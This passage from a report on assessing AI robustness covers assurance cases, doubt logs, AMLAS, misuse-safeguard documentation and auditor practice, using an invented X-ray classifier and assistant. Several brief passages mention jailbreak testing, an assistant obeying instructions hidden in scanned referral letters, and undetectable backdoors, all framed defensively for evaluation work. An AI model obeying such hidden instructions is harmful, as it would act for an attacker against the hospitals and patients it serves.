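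Many providers draw such cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of boxes and arrows, but indented text works for a small case. Even this short version shows that nobody has tested the referral route. The statement about versions is a side claim, the term *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses for an extra assumption that the argument needs. This claim would be harder to support for the assistant, because another company can update the language model.

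### Recording reasons for doubt

People who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed, so they may overlook its flaws. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) therefore calls for a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which only weaken the support for it. For example, the low detection rate on portable scanners rebuts the claim about decided images, while possible errors in the test labels would undercut it.

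A useful doubt is specific. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) divides each doubt into what the flaw is, where it applies and why it matters. The paper examines 171 doubts that an AI system raised about two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's cruise control and one for the protection system of CERN's particle accelerator. One doubt concerned CERN's reliance on a single system for detecting stray beams. Its "what" and "where" were specific, but its "why" was only that the detector might fail, which is true of any component.

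The X-ray provider might record these doubts:

| What | Where | Why | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low detection on portable scanners | Decided images | 48 of 60 detected; even the upper end of the interval is 88% | Upheld: the provider limits the main claim to fixed scanners |
| Wrong labels in the test | Test T9 | Radiologists may miss an urgent condition in a poor image, just as the classifier does | Refuted: the labels came from CT scans of the same patients |
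| Slow reading of referrals | Referred images | Many poor images may arrive together at night | Open |
| New image-processing software in a scanner | Decided images | The manufacturer may update it without notice | Accepted as a remaining risk, with weekly monitoring |

The first doubt narrows the provider's claim to fixed scanners. On these, the classifier detected 234 of 240 urgent cases (97.5%, with a lower bound of 94.7%), so the narrower claim has stronger support than the original. Hospitals with portable scanners need to know that the claim does not cover those machines.

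*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the severity of each doubt, the assumptions behind it, and a justification if the provider dismisses it. The provider dismissed the doubt about the labels because CT scans confirmed them. If a later test includes patients who had no CT scan, that reason does not cover their labels, and the doubt applies again.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a claim as unsupported until the people making it have refuted each doubt or accepted it as a remaining risk. Higher claims depend on the ones below them, so the one open doubt about referrals leaves the X-ray system's main claim unsupported.

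Counting doubts makes the case look stronger. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives the number of resolved doubts out of the total, here 3 out of 4. If the provider added 16 trivial doubts and answered them all, the score would rise to 19 out of 20, even though the referral problem would still be unsolved. The paper notes that the method does not define how much confidence each resolved doubt adds. *Defeater Cards* calls such trivial doubts "confidence-inflating" defeaters.

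### AMLAS

Writing an assurance case after development is risky because some of the evidence may no longer exist. Researchers at the University of York therefore designed a method that builds the case during development. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) first set out the method, which has six stages. Each stage produces documents that fill gaps in a ready-made argument.

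*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a model that finds stop signs for a self-driving car.

| Stage | In the stop-sign example |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames; report a false sign in under 1% of frames; place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
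| 2. Model requirements | Score at least 0.90 on a standard detection measure, across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage |
| 3. Data | Remove German signs that don't exist on British roads; add artificial images of heavy rain |
| 4. Training | Log each design choice and its reason; choose among the models that pass internal tests |
| 5. Verification | Test on separate, deliberately difficult images; find the level of fog at which the model fails |
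| 6. Deployment | Repeat the tests on the car's own computer, which stores the weights less precisely |

The step from the first stage to the second is the hardest to justify. The detection measure combines missed signs, false signs and position errors in one score, so a model could reach 0.90 by doing well on two and badly on the third. Paterson and colleagues therefore require the developer to show that a model with this score meets all three original requirements.

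Covering the conditions in the third stage also takes many images. The example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of light, obstruction and damage, which makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. Under the data requirement, the dataset must include images of every combination that can occur in reality.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), by a separate team, applies the whole method to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians. The process calls for 34 pieces of evidence. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* offers a prototype tool that assembles the case as developers add documents. A tool like this can reveal a missing document, but someone still has to judge whether the documents support the claim.

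AMLAS would suit the X-ray classifier well, since it deals mainly with models that learn from labelled examples. Researchers have applied it to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis and to one that helps diagnose prostate cancer. Use of the prostate system revealed that it could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the diseased tissue, a hazard its designers had not foreseen. The team therefore returned to the first stage to reconsider its hazard analysis.

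AMLAS was not designed for the language-model assistant. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to models that learn by trial and error, but those are a different kind of system. AMLAS also covers only the learned component. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) describe York's companion method for the complete product in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, updated in July 2026. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise safety metrics as one of the open questions. There is evidence that teams in several fields can use AMLAS, but none yet that it leads to safer products than other careful methods.

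### Documenting safeguards against misuse

For AI assistants, a closer model comes from the British government's AI testing body. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out five steps for documenting the safeguards that stop people from getting harmful help from an advanced model:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must withstand, and what the developer assumes.
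2. List the safeguards. Some block harmful answers, some keep attackers from getting access, and some keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence, for example from attack tests, and have outsiders either produce it or review it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* describes a lightweight template that helps developers apply these recommendations. The steps cover all the safeguards together, so they complement records on individual measures. Their most distinctive requirement is the reassessment plan, which is needed because a file that was accurate on the release date may be wrong a month later.

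The last step is in effect an assurance case. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer. The main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the expected risk of large-scale harm above a threshold T. Supporting claims are that the harmful test requests resemble real ones, and that the testers are on average more competent than the novices who might misuse the assistant.

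A test report has to explain how it handles account bans. Banning the testers would interrupt the main test, so in one method the developer lets them continue and adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received. A separate test measures how long it takes to get a new account, and this sets the penalty. If a tester needs 10 hours and would have been banned five times, at 4 hours per ban, the report should give the attacker's effort as 30 hours. It should also show the calculation, because a reader who sees only the total can't tell that two thirds of it comes from a different experiment.

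The case also includes the developer's reaction time. If fixing a new weakness takes up to a month, the developer must show that the risk would stay below T for that month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. This requirement is demanding. The calculation relies on experts' estimates of how long attackers would keep trying, so the structure of the case is more reliable than any exact risk figure it produces.

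The X-ray provider could use the same five steps for instructions hidden in referral letters. It would still have to name the attacker, list the safeguards and schedule new tests.

### Detail and secrecy

A file that is detailed enough to assess could also help an attacker or a competitor, or reveal patients' data. The UK AI Security Institute accepts that not everyone needs all the details of a safeguard. It recommends giving relevant outsiders the justification to review, and sees value in publishing a version with sensitive parts removed. This is a form of tiered disclosure, in which different readers get different amounts of detail. The invented provider might use four tiers:

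| Reader | Material |
|---|---|
| Public | Purpose, operating range, main results with referral rates, and known weaknesses that attackers can't exploit |
| Hospitals | Also results for each scanner type, and instructions for handling referrals |
| Assessor | Also thresholds, all test reports, unresolved doubts and descriptions of successful attacks |
| Assessor, at the provider's office | Also patient images, source code and the exact text of working attacks |

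The provider should decide what to withhold by asking who would be harmed if it were disclosed or left out. Hospitals don't need the text of a working attack to use the assistant safely, but to use the classifier safely they need to know that it misses one urgent case in five on portable scanners, even if that figure embarrasses the provider.

Information about some weaknesses can help both hospitals and attackers. If testers find that the assistant obeys instructions hidden in scanned letters, the provider could immediately tell hospitals to stop giving it scanned letters, explain the attack to the assessor, and publish the weakness after fixing it. In its guidance on systems that keep learning, AESIA encourages openness by asking providers to maintain a public database of lessons from failures.

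Removing text can also mislead readers if they take a shortened list of weaknesses for a complete one, so the public version should mark each omission and give the reason and the tier that contains the full text. It can include a checksum of the complete file so that an assessor can confirm the provider hasn't changed the file since publication.

Tiers don't help when the provider lacks the information. Punzi and colleagues identify this as a risk of building on a closed language model, but even an open model can be too complex for anyone to explain its behaviour. In such cases, the "dependencies" field should read "unknown" and list the question the supplier did not answer, the date of the request, and the tests the provider ran instead.

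## How an assessor examines the documentation

The assessor of the hypothetical X-ray system receives a file in which the provider chose the claims, ran the tests and wrote up the results. Whichever legal route applies, the assessor has to work out what the file proves, what it leaves out, and how long any favourable conclusion will remain valid.

### Fixing the scope and the access

The assessor starts by writing down the product version, the claims, the operating range, the criteria for passing, and anything the assessment leaves out. In this example, the scope includes version 2.4 of the X-ray classifier and its image-quality check, on six declared scanner models, and excludes the language-model assistant. Without that stated exclusion, a hospital could assume that a favourable conclusion covered the assistant too.

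*Towards the Assessment of Trustworthy AI* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2025) proposes a four-step scheme that also begins with the scope. The assessor chooses which properties to examine, selects checks from a catalogue of 21, collects evidence and evaluates it. The catalogue links its check on confidence intervals to reliability but not to robustness, so nothing would prompt an assessor who selected only the robustness checks to ask how uncertain a result is.

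The scope should also record what the provider lets the assessor see. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access.

| Access | What the assessor can do | What the assessor cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the system ("black-box") | Submit images and compare the answers with correct labels | Whether test patients were also in the training data; a proof that depends on the model's weights |
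| Inspecting the model ("white-box") | Read weights and activations, follow the gradient in an attack, rerun a proof | Where the training data came from; when the provider set a threshold; whether it left out failed tests |
| Reading code, data records and internal results ("outside-the-box") | Check for patient overlap, dates, labels and earlier results | Whether the supplied product behaves as the records state |

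An assessor who can only send queries may miss a harmful change to an image that an attacker with a stolen copy of the model would find quickly. An assessor who has all the records but cannot run the product may discover that test patients were also in the training data, but miss that the contrast software crashes on portable images. Even with all three kinds of access, an assessor cannot rule out a backdoor with an unknown trigger or tell whether radiologists will read referred images in time.

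### Comparing the claims with foreseeable failures

The assessor then checks that the claims cover the failures that matter, using a list that doesn't come only from the provider. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes thirteen assessments of AI systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. In one of them, the development team had checked its system's answers against curated question sets and had people review sensitive topics. But the team had no structured defence against prompt injection and no plan for AI-specific incidents. An assessor who checked only the team's existing tests would have missed both problems.

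*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, December 2025) maps 11 groups of legal requirements to 48 narrower requirements and 66 methods of verifying them. Each method is either a control, which examines a process or safeguard, or a test, which examines behaviour. Each targets one or more of the data, the model, the provider's processes and the finished product. Seven of the methods concern robustness.

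| Requirement | Tests | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience and reliability | Stress testing; drift detection; fault injection | Backup components |
| Robustness to attacks | Attack testing by a "red team" | – |
| Fallback | – | Handover to a person |
| Accuracy and uncertainty | Calibration of confidence | – |

The X-ray assessor could use this list to notice that a file contains no fault-injection test. The list is less useful for judging a test that the file does contain, because most of the methods check whether a test took place and none sets a pass mark. It also has no separate method for measuring accuracy on noisy inputs. Buscemi and colleagues do not present the mapping as exhaustive, and they expect others to add methods for particular sectors.

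### Tracing each claim to its evidence

For each claim, the assessor follows the provider's numbering to the measure, the test report and the results for individual images. In the X-ray file, claim C2 leads to test T9, where the assessor can recount the 282 detections among 300 decided cases. The assessor also checks whether the images match the claim, since only 60 of the 300 came from portable scanners.

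The evidence listed for a claim may not support it. Buscemi and colleagues illustrate their mapping with a system that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. The entry for calibration mentions confidence intervals and adjustable thresholds, but neither shows that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Other entries contain instructions rather than findings, such as an instruction to ensure that simpler rules take over if the model fails. The example covers all seven robustness methods except fault injection, and gives no measured results for any of them. It explains how to use the mapping, but an assessor could not accept it as proof of robustness.

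### Confirming the version

The assessor computes checksums of the supplied files and compares them with those in the test report. The comparison should cover the model, the threshold and the image-preparation software. If the provider does not supply the files, the assessor can send a fixed set of images to the system and compare its answers with the recorded ones. This reveals many changes but misses any that affect only other images.

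In the Scania example, the stress-test entry mentions only "baseline models", so an assessor would have to ask whether the final system underwent the same test. The X-ray assistant's language model runs on another company's computers. The assessor can record its version name and the date, but cannot confirm that the model stayed the same.

### Repeating tests and adding new ones

Repeating every test would usually cost too much, so the assessor repeats those that matter most to the conclusion or that the system only just passed. Test T9 meets both conditions. If the assessor runs the same version of the system on the same images, and the test involves no randomness, every answer should match the provider's record.

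Repeating the provider's test can confirm that the provider reported its results correctly, but it cannot reveal that the provider chose easy images. The assessor might therefore collect 100 urgent images from fixed scanners at two other hospitals. Suppose the system gives a decision on all of them and detects 91 (91%), compared with 234 of 240 (97.5%) in the provider's test. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. The new rate is still above the 90% criterion, but the lower end of its confidence interval is 83.8%, so the test neither confirms nor refutes the claim. The assessor needs more images and should look for differences between the hospitals.

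The assessor should not share new test images with the provider, who could otherwise tune the next version of the system to them. New tests matter even more for attacks, since defences often fail against attacks designed to get around them.

### A conclusion that can expire

Suppose that 300 further images from the two hospitals bring the lower end above 90%. The assessor's conclusion might then read as follows.

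| Part | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Supported | Version 2.4 detects at least 90% of the urgent images it decides from declared fixed scanners |
| Not supported | The same claim for portable scanners; timely reading of referred images |
| Not examined | The assistant; attacks that require the model's weights |
| Access | Queries, test records and checksums of the installed files |
| Expires | When the model, threshold or image software changes, when a hospital adds a new scanner model, or after 12 months |

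Poretschkin points out in *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?* that a test result can lose its validity when the system or its surroundings change significantly. The assessor's conclusion therefore needs a list of changes that would invalidate it before its expiry date, such as a system update, and the expiry date itself in case nobody notices a change, such as a gradual shift in the patient population.

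Reassessing the system after every small change would be wasteful, as one practitioner told Owotogbe and colleagues. The assessor can instead name the changes that could affect each claim. A new threshold would affect detection, for example, while new wording on a help page would not.

### The 44 audit requirements

In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues published the requirements that they had derived from their 74 studies, after screening 2,890 records. Four groups of these requirements bear most directly on the assessor's work:

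- **Scope.** The audit states the claim, the system boundary, the disturbances and the assumptions, and justifies any exclusions.
- **Evidence.** The report identifies the system, data and test conditions behind the conclusion, and explains how missing cases or restricted access limit it.
- **Trade-offs.** The audit compares properties such as accuracy, cost, fairness and privacy before and after a robustness measure.
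- **Reassessment.** A new assessment follows at planned intervals and after important changes, including the discovery of new attacks. It identifies which earlier conclusions the change affects.

The 128 practitioners rated 43 requirements, and 81.2% of their ratings expressed agreement. The researchers called a requirement "strongly supported" if at least 75% of respondents agreed with it and the median rating was at least 4 out of 5. Two requirements did not meet this standard, one to involve stakeholders according to their exposure to risk (71.88% agreed) and one on robustness measures during training (73.44%).

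These two results are close to the rest. The requirement on training had 94 supporters, and independent review, which counted as strongly supported, had 97. The wording may also have mattered. In the list of ratings, audits "apply" training measures, which is an engineer's job. In the final version, which nobody rated, audits assess whether such measures work.

Nobody rated the 44th requirement either, because it came from two respondents' comments after the researchers had written the survey. It may be the most important requirement on the list for the X-ray assistant. It requires the audit to identify external models, data, software and services, assess how their failure or change could affect the system, and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion.

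The survey is weak evidence about what experienced auditors think. The researchers invited 1,720 people, and 8.31% responded. Of the 128 valid respondents, 57% were aged 18 to 24, 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and only 42 had taken part in such an audit or assessment. People who answer a survey about auditing may also favour auditing more than others do. Deloitte, which sells audits, helped fund the study but had no role in its design or analysis.

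The researchers did not test the requirements in real audits. The list is a reasonable guide to what an audit should cover, but there is no evidence yet that using it improves audits.

### Trials of the Fraunhofer catalogue

According to the foreword of Poretschkin and colleagues' catalogue, scientists at Fraunhofer IAIS, the institute that wrote it, successfully used it in pilot assessments with companies. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, an outside team, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), used it to assess EmoPy, open-source software that recognises emotions in faces, as used in an art installation where a film changes with the viewer's expression.

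The catalogue gave the assessment a clear structure but was cumbersome and slow to use. EmoPy no longer had an active development team. Some of its original developers answered questions, but the assessors had to get everything else from existing documents. No one was available to correct the shortcomings they listed, so they could only pass or fail EmoPy as it was.

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) therefore rebuilt the model and assessed it again. At first they could not tell whether it worked equally well for different groups of people, because the data lacked adequate information on race, age and other characteristics. Technical tests revealed further problems with consistency, test procedures and documentation. After changing the data and the model, they concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

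That conclusion has limits. The researchers lacked time to assess the catalogue's other four dimensions, some of which also carried medium risk. They matched the rebuilt model to EmoPy's published design and results, but acknowledge that it may behave differently in some cases. The rebuilt model was acceptable for studying the assessment process, but a real assessor could not apply the result to the original installation. The researchers also could not establish compliance with the AI Act, because the catalogue does not replace harmonised standards.

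*From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), a paper on job-matching software, similarly says that the catalogue works well for organising an assessment but requires a lot of documentation. It adds that a catalogue can reveal missing documents and unclear system boundaries.

### Self-assessment or independent review

A provider's own engineers know the system, have full access and can repair a fault as soon as they find it. Autischer and colleagues' second trial supports this, since the people who found the problems also fixed them, but they then judged their own repairs. A development team may want its system to pass, and its tests may rest on the same mistaken assumptions as the system's design.

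Poretschkin considers independent evaluation a reliable way to build trust. Whether that trust is justified depends on the evaluator's access and incentives. An outsider who can only send queries may miss a fault that an employee could find in the logs, and an outsider chosen and paid by the provider may be reluctant to fail the system. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore want the audit to state who chose and paid the auditor, and whether the auditor helped build the system. In their survey, 76% of respondents supported independent review, 20% were neutral and 4% disagreed.

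Neither that survey nor the catalogue trials compared how many faults insiders and outsiders find in the same system. For a product like the X-ray classifier, it makes sense to use both. The provider can test throughout development, and an outsider with access to the records can repeat and extend the tests before release.

### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgement

A fixed threshold makes results comparable and prevents a provider from choosing an easy target. But the right threshold depends on the harm from each kind of error, and a precise criterion may measure the wrong thing. Anisetti and colleagues set criteria for each case and give the example of a model that outlines tumours in MRI scans. Its data pass the diversity check if they come from at least three scanner manufacturers and include three types of scan. This criterion is easy to verify, but a dataset with 10,000 images from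 one manufacturer and five from each of two others could pass.

Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that standards set the minimum evidence and the reporting rules but let thresholds vary with the domain and the risk. The assessor then needs access to dated records to check that the provider justified the threshold and set it before the test. If the assessor can only query the system, a published threshold is safer because the provider cannot have chosen it to fit the results.

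*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) uses grades from A to G instead of a pass mark. The German engineering association VDE published it as VDE SPEC 90012. Eight questions cover robustness and reliability by design, including the operating range, data quality, testing, changing conditions and attacks. Two more cover robustness and reliability in operation. For testing, an A requires live tests across the operating range and in other reasonably foreseeable situations, while virtual tests within the range are enough for a C.

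The assessor converts the grades to scores, from 0 for A to 6 for G, and rounds the average to get the group's grade. If seven design questions get an A and one gets a G, the average is 0.75, which rounds to 1, a B. If the question that gets a G is marked as a necessary condition, the whole group gets a G. For other questions, the group's grade can hide a complete failure, so a buyer should ask for all eight grades.

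A provider can get an A on the question about attacks by defining its security measures and documenting them with the product, without showing that they withstand an attack. VDE SPEC 90012 also sets no minimum grade, leaving that to companies, users and authorities. It is better suited to comparing how thoroughly providers have prepared than to deciding whether a system is robust enough.

### Checklists or argued cases

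With a checklist, assessors ask the same questions about every system and can easily see what is missing. But they may tick an item without learning whether the system works. In the MRI example, the team trained the model across several sites without pooling the sites' data. Assessors can tick one item if someone compared this model with one trained on pooled data, whatever the comparison showed.

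An assurance case requires the provider to explain why the evidence supports the claim, which can expose gaps such as the untested referral route in the X-ray example. But a skilled writer can make weak evidence sound convincing, and two providers may build such different arguments that an assessor struggles to compare their systems. An assessor of a high-risk system needs to find omissions, where checklists work better, and also decide whether the available evidence is sufficient, where assurance cases work better.

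### Whether assessors agree with one another

If two competent assessors can read the same file and reach opposite conclusions, a certificate depends partly on who issued it. The percentage of matching judgements can be misleading here, because two assessors who approve nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of matching judgements and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose two assessors judge 50 robustness claims. Both accept 40, both reject 4, and each rejects 3 that the other accepts. They agree on 88% of the claims, but chance alone would give about 76%, so kappa is only 0.50. Of the 10 claims that at least one of them rejected, they agreed on just 4.

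Owotogbe and colleagues measured agreement between the two researchers who selected their studies, but not between auditors. The two researchers agreed on 94.22% of 606 papers, with a kappa of 0.741, and settled the other 35 by discussion. Deciding whether a paper meets written criteria is probably easier than deciding whether evidence supports a robustness claim, so auditors may well agree less.

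The researchers suggest that several auditors assess the same system, with and without the requirements, and compare their scopes, evidence requests, tests and conclusions. They do not expect identical reports, because experts can have good reasons to differ. But readers should be able to trace a disagreement to its cause, such as a different threshold or one auditor's lack of access to the training data.
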